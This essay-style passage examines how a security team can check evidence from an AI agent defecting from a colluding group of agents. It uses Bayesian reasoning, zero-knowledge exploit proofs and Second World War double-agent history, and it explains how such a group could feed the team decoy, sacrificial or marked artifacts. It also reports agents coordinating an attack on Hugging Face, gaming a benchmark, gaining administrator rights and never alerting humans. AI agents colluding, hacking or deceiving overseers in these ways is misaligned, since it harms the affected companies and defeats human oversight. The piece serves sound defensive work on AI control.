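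### A flaw is not a plan

The same is true of the defector's program. If it passes, the release server has a flaw, and the team should repair it whether or not they believe the defector. But a pass doesn't confirm the reported collusion, because the defector might have written the program that morning.

This makes passing the test much weaker evidence when the artifact is an exploit than when it is a decoding key. The number of vulnerabilities that curl's developers had confirmed in 2026 reached 81 in November, even though people have been inspecting the software for almost thirty years. A company's internal software has probably had less scrutiny, so a capable agent has a good chance of finding a flaw there on request.

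The team can measure that chance as it would for jailbreak strings, by asking ten comparable agents to produce an exploit on isolated copies. Suppose six succeed. If a true claim passes 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and a pass raises the probability that the bloc prepared the exploit from 10% to only 14%. With just ten agents, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 26% to 88%, so the probability after a pass could be anywhere from 10% to 28%.

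Exploit code also isn't always a sign of bad intentions. An agent that tests the company's security needs it for its job. Software developers turn reproducers into permanent tests to make sure an old flaw doesn't return, so code that triggers a flaw may be in a shared folder for an innocent reason.

### Tying the code to the bloc

As with a trigger, the team needs to test where the program came from. The defector should say where other copies are before the team looks for them, and the team should check who wrote each file it finds. A copy in a folder that the defector could write to proves little, since the defector could have put it there. A copy that an accused agent saved in its own private storage is much better evidence.

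Suppose the team has a 50% chance of finding such a copy if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Finding one then gives a likelihood ratio of 25, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 14% to 81%. The 2% has to include both the chance of innocent work on the flaw and the chance that the defector sent the accused agent the file.

An exploit's date is also useful evidence. A company's backup system may store a hash of each file. If a backup from March contains the hash of the defector's program, that exact program existed in March. The hash doesn't show who wrote the program, but it rules out an exploit written just to support the report. The date is most informative if it precedes any public announcement of the flaw. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar ones, so an exploit that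 appears shortly after an announcement could easily have come from one of these searches instead of from collusion.

The bloc might also have divided the program among several agents. If three of the accused each hold a piece, and the pieces join to form a file with the same hash as the defector's program, the match cannot be a coincidence. The team still has to establish who distributed the pieces and whether the recipients knew what they had.

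Pieces that merely resemble the defector's program are harder to interpret. The curl project often gets very detailed duplicate reports from people using AI, which suggests that separate models find the same flaws and describe them in similar ways, so the team should look for shared details that the flaw doesn't require, such as an unused line or a misspelled comment. It can ask uninvolved agents to write exploits for the same flaw and count how many include those details.

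Even a shared program may be only a precaution or an experiment. To show a plan, the team needs evidence of what the agents meant to do with it, such as a message that assigns tasks or sets a time.

### What the July records established

The records of the attack on Hugging Face are an example of such evidence. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so investigators had to reconstruct it from those records.

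Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The transcripts recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

Any agent could post under any name, so the board alone couldn't show who had written what. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents began signing messages cryptographically only on July 13. The investigators therefore matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that posted them. From a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant posts.

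They could then follow the collaboration from one agent to the next. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of others switched to the new project. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Among 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

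The transcripts also showed what the agents were trying to do. According to an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored them, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Somebody who saw only the exploit code might have assumed that the agents were stealing answers to their tasks. The security team would similarly find some of its best evidence of a plan in the accused agents' written reasoning, though agents may not write down everything that influences them.

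Several matters remained unsettled.

- The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing messages on the board, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights over the underlying system by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board.
- Some agents communicated through other channels, which the copy didn't include.
- The transcripts may contain subtler falsifications than the small tests that the investigators found.
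- They didn't know why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time on July 12.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A company investigating a bloc should use a different model from the one the accused agents run on and have people check the most important findings. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings of its investigation, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

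No agent reported the attack to humans. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered raising the alarm about other agents' behaviour, and none that tried. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on June 27 led OpenAI's staff to an improvised message board, but that they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. An agent that explained what the board was for might have changed that decision. Pointing to the board and the transcripts would have helped far more than handing over a piece of exploit code.

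### Proving that an exploit works without revealing it

A defector may refuse to hand over its exploit because it has nothing else to bargain with. Once the team has the exploit, it can repair the flaw and break its promise to the defector. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the defector could use one to prove that it has a working exploit while keeping the exploit secret.

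In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this for real software. It translates the vulnerable program into a very large mathematical circuit that simulates the program step by step. The circuit checks that every step follows the program's rules and detects a forbidden event, such as writing outside the memory set aside for an image. The prover supplies the exploit as a secret input, then exchanges messages with the verifier until the verifier is convinced that the prover knows an input that causes the forbidden event in a valid run.

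The researchers tested the system on three known flaws in old versions of public software. One was in FFmpeg, which processes video, one in GRIT, which converts images for a games console, and one in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, let attackers read private data from servers.

| Software | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
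| GRIT | 5,000 | 4 minutes | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

These times are for a machine with 128 processor cores. They are manageable for a single important claim, but this speed is far too slow for a flaw that takes a billion steps to reach.

The proof does reveal to the verifier which program has the flaw, what type of flaw it is, and an upper limit on the number of steps. For OpenSSL, the researchers also had to mark which data was private and where it might leak, and the verifier has to check that the marks are sensible. Their method doesn't report false leaks, so a successful proof is strong evidence of a leak. A failed proof is weak evidence that there isn't any, because the method misses some real leaks.

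Later work extends the idea to smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone could prove that a secret series of transactions would drain a contract's funds. The proof would reveal only short fingerprints of the system's state before and after the transactions. Because the circuit follows the same rules as the live blockchain, a valid proof shows that the exploit would work there too. Cheesecloth's proofs are less direct because they use an emulation of the program's operating system and libraries.

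In the running case, a zero-knowledge proof would probably add little. The defector runs on the company's computers, so the team can read its files, and the defector would have to enter the exploit into a machine the company controls to produce the proof. The method is more useful when the defector runs on another organisation's computers. It also helps if the team wants evidence before deciding whether to accept dangerous code, since it can check the proof without running the exploit on a copy of the server.

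The secret may also lose its value quickly. Once the team knows that the release server's software has a memory flaw, its own agents can search for the flaw. If they find it in a day, the defector has little left to sell. A defector worried about this might prefer an outside tester that both sides trust. The tester could run the exploit, report only whether it worked, and release the code after the company had committed to the agreed payment.

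A proof that the exploit works doesn't show who wrote it. In principle, the defector could also prove that the secret exploit matches a hash in the company's March backups. The team would then know, before seeing any of the code, that the exploit existed in March. It would still need the records around that backup to connect the file to the five accused agents.

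## Decoy artifacts supplied by the bloc

A decoy is an artifact that the bloc lets a defector have to mislead the verifier. For example, if the company's March backups contain the defector's exploit, the program is at least that old, but the bloc may have left the exploit there for a defector to find. Most of the tests so far guard against a defector that cheats alone, such as by passing off a jailbreak string as a trigger. A group can prepare better material and deliver it through a defector that believes it is genuine.

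### Fed or sent

The bloc can feed false material to a member that later defects sincerely, or send a loyal member to pose as a defector. The artifact may be the same in both cases, so a function test can't distinguish them, but the team should treat the two agents very differently. A sincere defector will help the team find out which of its artifacts are false, and the rest of its knowledge is still useful. An agent sent by the bloc chooses its errors to do the most harm and may report the team's questions to the other members.

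The best evidence is in the defector's records. If the bloc fed the defector a false trigger, a message or file probably delivered it, and the team can look for the date and the sender. If the bloc sent the defector, a copy of the defector archived just before it came forward may still have the instructions in its context. A false artifact that appears nowhere in the records is a bad sign, because the defector may have invented it or received it through a channel it hasn't mentioned.

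Unexpected questions can help too. The best-documented use of false informants is the Double-Cross System of the Second World War, in which the British security service, MI5, turned German spies into double agents who told Germany what Britain wanted it to hear. Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, puts their number at 120. The historian J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that approved their messages, wrote an official report on the work in 1945. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), he explains how British interrogators caught spies who claimed to have escaped through France and Spain. An interrogator would ask about the ferry at a river that had only a bridge, and a spy who had never made the journey would describe the ferry.

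The British protected their own agents from such questions by having them actually do what they reported doing. If the Germans wanted a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there to look. A bloc could similarly stage an exchange of false keys in front of a future defector. The defector would then have real memories and logs of the exchange, so the unexpected questions that expose an invented exchange would not reveal that this one was staged.

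An agent caught supplying a decoy can also claim that the bloc fooled it. Double agents repeatedly told the Germans about preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came, and their British handlers expected this to expose them. According to Masterman, the Germans instead thought that the British had dropped the plan, or that honest agents had seen preparations staged to deceive them. For example, the landing craft that the agents reported were there, but they were dummies. The security team should therefore ask for a record of how the defector obtained a false artifact before accepting this excuse.

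### Four types of decoy

| Type | Example in the running case | What the bloc wants |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Five words that do nothing | To waste the team's time or discredit a sincere defector |
| Sacrificial | A working trigger that the bloc no longer needs | To make the team trust the defector's other statements |
| Misdirecting | A working key with a note that names an innocent agent as its author | To get the team to act against the wrong agent |
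| Marked | A slightly different trigger for each member | To learn from the team's reaction who leaked it |

The types overlap. A misdirecting or marked decoy can be a working artifact or a useless one.

A fabricated decoy can fool a verifier who looks for signs of an effect without testing the effect itself. In January 1943, the Germans expected their agent Eddie Chapman, who was secretly working for the British, to blow up an aircraft factory's power plant. MI5's *Eddie Chapman* describes how the British built damaged transformers from wood and papier-mâché, scattered rubble, and painted sheets to look like ruined walls from the air. They also placed a false report in a newspaper. The Germans were delighted and later awarded Chapman the Iron Cross. A log entry recording that the backdoor fired is likewise only a sign of the effect, so the security team has to run the model itself.

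The British also made small sacrifices. In November 1941, they set off a real incendiary bomb in a food store to restore the reputation of two double agents whom the Germans had sent as saboteurs. The fire had to be large enough for the newspapers to report but small enough for the fire brigade to put out.

Masterman describes a British plan to misdirect the Germans with radio messages hinting that certain German officials in Belgium were secretly seeking peace. The aim was to set the German leaders there against one another. The British dropped the plan because the department responsible for propaganda couldn't decide what it wanted. A bloc could similarly use an innocent agent's name or style in messages it expects the team to decode.

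### When a decoy pays

A decoy is worthwhile for the bloc if

chance of acceptance × gain from misleading > making cost + value given up.

The figures in the table are invented, and the gain is 100 whenever the team accepts the decoy. The cost column combines the cost of making the decoy and the value given up.

| Decoy | Chance of acceptance | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, no function test | 70% | 1 | 69 |
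| Fabricated, with a function test | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Sacrificial, with or without a test | 90% | 30 | 60 |

A function test changes the bloc's best option from a fabricated decoy to a sacrificial one. The bloc's net gain falls only from 69 to 60, but it now has to give up something real, which the team can repair or block. The bloc would return to fabricated decoys only if more than 61% of them passed the test, so even a mediocre test would force this change.

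Sacrificial decoys are much harder to make unprofitable. If the other figures stay the same, the team would have to accept fewer than 30% of them, cut the bloc's gain from 100 to about 33, or raise its loss from 30 to 90. The team can't easily reject more of them, because they really work, so it has to change the gain or the loss.

The bloc's gain from a decoy depends on what else the team does because it trusts the defector. The bloc gains little if a working trigger only leads the team to repair the customer-service model, but it may gain a great deal if the team also believes the defector's statement that there are no other backdoors. The team can limit this gain by treating each artifact as support only for the claim it tests.

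### True but cheap information

The Double-Cross System worked mainly by sacrificing true information to the Germans. From January 1941 to May 1945, Masterman's committee met weekly and weighed how much each disclosure would harm Britain against what it might gain. An agent usually needed a long record of truthful reports before the Germans would believe an important lie. But Masterman says the harm was usually modest, because many agents became established without giving away anything especially secret.

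A deceiver can supply true information and lose almost nothing by it. Juan Pujol, codenamed GARBO, ran a network of imaginary spies for the British. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of these spies reported by letter that a convoy had left Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5's *Agent GARBO* explains that the letter was postmarked well before the landings but arrived too late to be of use. The Germans told Pujol they were sorry about the delay but called the reports "magnificent".

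In June 1944, Pujol also tried to warn the Germans of the Normandy landings a few hours in advance. Their radio operator missed the appointment, which made Pujol look more reliable. Three days after the landings, Pujol told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. MI5 reports that the Germans kept 21 divisions there through July and August.

To counter sacrificial decoys, the team can weight each artifact by the damage it could still do when the team receives it. A trigger for a model that the company retires next week would then count for little, as would an exploit for a flaw that the next software update will remove. Weighting artifacts by the damage they could have done would stop the bloc from gaining much trust with a trivial one, but it is a worse measure. It would have given the North African letter a very high score, because the letter might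 have led to the loss of an Allied fleet if it had arrived earlier.

Even this measure can mislead, because the bloc's loss depends on what it has left. If the bloc has five ways into the release server, it loses very little by giving up one, even though that one could do serious damage.

Weighting alone also doesn't make decoys unprofitable. If the bloc gains *k* for each unit of value it gives up, and the team accepts 90% of its decoys, sacrifices of any size are profitable when *k* is above about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9), ignoring the effort of making the decoys. In the earlier example, *k* is 3.3. The bloc would make a larger sacrifice when it wanted more trust.

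The people who recruited a defector should also not be the ones who judge it. German military intelligence officers depended on their own agents' reputations for prestige and probably for income, and Masterman says they defended those agents against almost any doubt. Germany spent about £85,000 on agents whom the British controlled. The British once deliberately ran an agent badly, hoping that the Germans would notice and that the other agents would look genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him.

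### What the bloc has to foresee and control

In the model, the decoy always reaches the verifier. This assumption is reasonable if the bloc itself sends the defector. If the bloc instead prepares a decoy in case somebody defects, it has to do the work of making one even if nobody defects.

Suppose the cost of 30 consists of 5 to make the decoy and 25 for the value given up when a defector hands it over. If the chance of defection is 5%, the expected gain is 0.05 × (90 − 25), or 3.25, which is less than the 5 needed to make the decoy. Making it is worthwhile only if the chance of defection is above about 8%. A company that announces generous rewards for defectors may raise the chance above that level and give the bloc a reason to prepare decoys.

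The bloc also has to control what its members know, because a defector that has both the decoy and the real key will hand over both. Members need the real key to read messages, so the bloc can withhold it only from agents that do little of the work, and it has to guess which of those might defect. If the members are copies of one model, the bloc may have little to base that guess on. Decoys can also mislead loyal members, which may try to use a trigger that does nothing.

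Some groups share too much for this to work. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one agent's method spread to hundreds of others through the message board. A bloc that shares information this way could still invent decoys after a member disappears, but it couldn't make that member forget what it had read.

The British had advantages that a bloc would probably lack. After France fell in 1940, few people could travel between Britain and the Continent, so the Germans had few other sources to check their agents against. The British also intercepted German messages and could see which reports the Germans believed. Masterman warns that such good fortune would "surely not occur again". A company can check a defector's story against its own logs, backups and models. It should keep the investigation on systems that no agent can read, so that the bloc won't know which decoys are working.

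A verifier can also be too suspicious. During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence received a huge amount of genuine material from the Cambridge Five, its British agents, one of whom worked inside MI5. According to Andrew, Moscow came to find the material too good to be true and decided in 1943 that the five were part of a British deception. It changed its mind only a few months before the Normandy landings. A bloc might therefore benefit from a decoy that the team is sure to detect, if the team then discards everything else a sincere defector has provided.

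### Decoys that spoil a collection of evidence

A decoy can also do harm without convincing anybody, if the team uses it to build a detector. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed this with worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Some worms change most of their content in each copy, but a few bytes must stay the same for the attack to work. A system called Polygraph looked for those bytes in a pool of suspicious traffic and turned them into a signature, a pattern other computers could use to block the worm.

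Polygraph's developers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the traffic in its pool was harmless. Perdisci and colleagues built their own version, because the software wasn't public, and simulated a worm that sends a fake message along with each copy of itself. The fake shares some long random strings with that copy but lacks the essential bytes. Polygraph groups messages by the rarest strings they have in common, so it tends to pair each copy with its own fake and miss the bytes that all the copies share.

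Polygraph could also score strings, giving each one points for being more common in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic. To defeat this method, the researchers filled the fakes with fragments of strings that appear in a modest share of normal web requests. In one test, the strictest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged about 12% of normal requests. Any stricter threshold missed every copy of the worm.

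The table shows how often all three of Polygraph's methods failed to produce a useful signature.

| Filler strings in the fakes | One fake per copy | Two fakes per copy |
|---|---|---|
| First pair (45 runs) | 44% | 62% |
| Second pair (20 runs) | 20% | 85% |

With one fake per copy, at least one method still worked in most runs. But the attack did much more damage than you'd expect from the reported 80% tolerance, because that figure was for noise that wasn't designed to mislead the system.

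The security team would face the same problem if it trained a detector on 100 status updates that the defector called coded. If the bloc had faked half of them, the detector might learn the wrong pattern. Perdisci and colleagues conclude that the defence has to come earlier, in deciding what enters the training pool. The fakes in their study couldn't infect anything, so testing each message for that ability would have removed them. The security team could admit only updates that the defector's key turns into readable text.

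The team has to test every artifact, though. One way to collect suspicious traffic is to let worms infect a bait computer and record everything the computer then sends. A fake can't infect the computer, but once a real worm does, the computer sends out both worms and fakes, and both enter the pool. The team would make the same mistake if it tested one artifact, decided that the defector was genuine, and accepted the rest untested.

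### Marked artifacts and visible reactions

A marked document differs slightly for each recipient, so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. In 2008, a Tesla employee sent a blog a letter saying that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Elon Musk later said that Tesla had found the leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces after each sentence. The Intercept (2022) points out that a 2015 biography of Musk tells the story differently, so it is uncertain whether the spaces caught anyone. Six gaps between sentences, each with one or two spaces, allow 2⁶ = 64 versions, enough to give each of the company's forty agents a different one.

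A bloc could mark a trigger in the same way. Backdoors often respond to strings that only partly match the planted trigger, so the bloc could give each member a different working version. If the team blocks the exact string the defector supplied, the bloc can try all the versions and see which one has stopped working.

Delaying any visible reaction hides the timing of the leak, which matters if the bloc knows when the defector was talking to the team. But blocking one exact string still shows which version leaked, even a month later, so the team also needs a reaction that would be the same for every version, such as removing the whole backdoor or replacing the model. If the team has two defectors, it can compare their copies, and any difference may be a mark.

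Sometimes it is safest not to react. An article on beSpacific says that a publisher may have to withhold a leaked document, or not write about it at all, to protect a source. In the running case, the team can wait with little harm while the customer-service model is unreleased, and it can give an ordinary reason for a late launch. If the model were serving customers, every day of delay might expose more accounts.

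The British lost a source by reacting visibly. One of their double agents passed documents to the Germans through Calvo, the press attaché at the Spanish embassy in London. In February 1942, the authorities arrested Calvo to break up a Spanish spy ring, although the double agent's handlers objected. Masterman writes that the arrest closed the best channel the British ever had for documents and put other agents in danger. His general advice was to avoid irrevocable acts wherever possible.

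### Choosing questions at random

A defector that chooses what to talk about can stay on subjects the bloc has prepared it for. British double agents did this. If the Germans pressed an agent about troops in East Anglia, the agent might mention rumours of important movements in Scotland and offer to go there, and the Germans seldom refused.

The team should therefore pick some of its questions at random. If the defector chooses which conversations the team checks, it will choose real ones. Suppose it has described 50 conversations with the accused agents and invented ten of them. If the team picks ten of the 50 at random and checks them against system records, the chance that it misses all the invented ones is only about 8%.

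Random questions also reveal less about what the team suspects. In August 1941, the Germans sent one of their agents, who was really working for Britain, to the United States with a list of questions. A third of the list was about Hawaii, and Pearl Harbor in particular. Masterman thought this clearly showed that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States entered the war, though nobody acted on it. If the team asks only about the release server, an agent sent by the bloc learns that the team is worried about it. The team can hide its urgent questions among random ones about other systems.

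This works only where the team can check the answers. It also can't expose a sincere defector's false beliefs if the bloc staged the events that led to them, because the records will match the defector's account.

### Estimating what is missing

If two members of the bloc defect independently, the team can estimate completeness from how much their disclosures overlap. Suppose one hands over 12 artifacts and the other 10, and four are on both lists. The second defector knew four of the first one's 12 artifacts, or a third. If it knew a third of everything, its ten artifacts suggest a total of 30:

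estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different artifacts, so about 12 are still unseen. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate is rough because the lists share only four artifacts, and a true total of 20 or 40 wouldn't be surprising.

Decoys can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the bloc gives both defectors the same six sacrificial decoys. The lists now have 18 and 16 artifacts, with ten in common, so the estimated total is 18 × 16 ÷ 10, or about 29. The team has already seen 24 of these. Because of the extra overlap, it thinks it has nearly finished and expects to find only about five more, rather than the 12 it would have expected without decoys.

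The bloc can also push the estimate up. If it gives each defector a different set of six decoys, the lists have 18 and 16 artifacts with four in common, and the estimated total rises to 72. The team might then spend months looking for artifacts that don't exist.

| Decoys | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 |
| The same six for both defectors | 29 | 5 |
| Six different ones for each | 72 | 42 |

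Function tests remove fabricated decoys from these lists but leave sacrificial ones in. The estimate can also go wrong without any decoys. If every member knows the most important artifacts and few know the rest, the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. If the bloc divides its secrets between separate teams, the lists from two defectors on different teams may have no artifacts in common, and the formula gives no answer.

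If the bloc sent both defectors, the overlap between their artifacts shows only what the bloc wanted the team to think. Masterman's committee took care to keep its agents' reports from contradicting each other too plainly or looking too much alike. The estimate is most useful when the defectors came forward separately, had no contact afterwards, and learned of their artifacts in different ways.

### Planted test items

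If there is only one defector, the team could estimate what share of artifacts it reports by planting some before anyone defects. For example, the team might leave ten harmless notes that look like coded instructions in files the agents use. If system records show that a later defector read all ten, and it reports six, its recall rate is 60%. If it also hands over 12 of the bloc's artifacts, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. With only ten planted notes, the 95% confidence interval for the recall rate is 26% to 88%, so the total could be anywhere from 14 to 46.

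The method assumes that the defector is equally likely to report planted and real items. An agent sent by the bloc wouldn't be, because reporting the company's notes doesn't harm the bloc. It might report nine of the ten notes and only 12 of the bloc's 40 artifacts. The team would then estimate that there were 13 artifacts and conclude that it had nearly all of them.

The deception itself is also open to objection. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs already have good reason to distrust what humans tell them, because humans control what they see and often test them in invented situations. An AI offered payment for evidence of its own misalignment might suspect another test and expect not to be paid. The post therefore proposes a list of situations in which developers would never deceive an AI. The list includes offers to pay AIs for such evidence and offers to pay them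 for monitoring other models that may be misaligned.

However, the post objects less to honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that developers use to test a model. Honeypots look different from a negotiation, so a simple policy can allow them and still forbid lies about deals. Notes planted during ordinary work months before a defection seem closer to a honeypot. But if the team later cuts the defector's payment for missing some of these notes, the notes become part of the deal, and other agents may hear about it.

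Redwood Research suggests getting around much of the problem by telling AIs that some of what they have seen is false, without saying which parts. The company could announce that it sometimes plants test items. When it makes an offer, it could repeat this and promise that everything in the offer is true. The post also proposes an "honesty string", a fixed text that developers would include only when everything they tell the AI is true. The team would have to use the string carefully here, because a planted note might still be in the defector's context when the offer arrives.

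A third proposal is to compensate AIs that lose out by helping, especially if humans deceived them. Under such a policy, a defector that wasted effort on the company's planted notes would not receive less compensation as a result.

The announcement would make the measurement somewhat worse. A sincere defector might leave out real artifacts that it mistook for planted ones, which would make its recall hard to interpret. An agent sent by the bloc would know to report anything that looked planted. The team should therefore treat high recall as weak evidence that the report is complete, and low recall as a good reason to keep looking.
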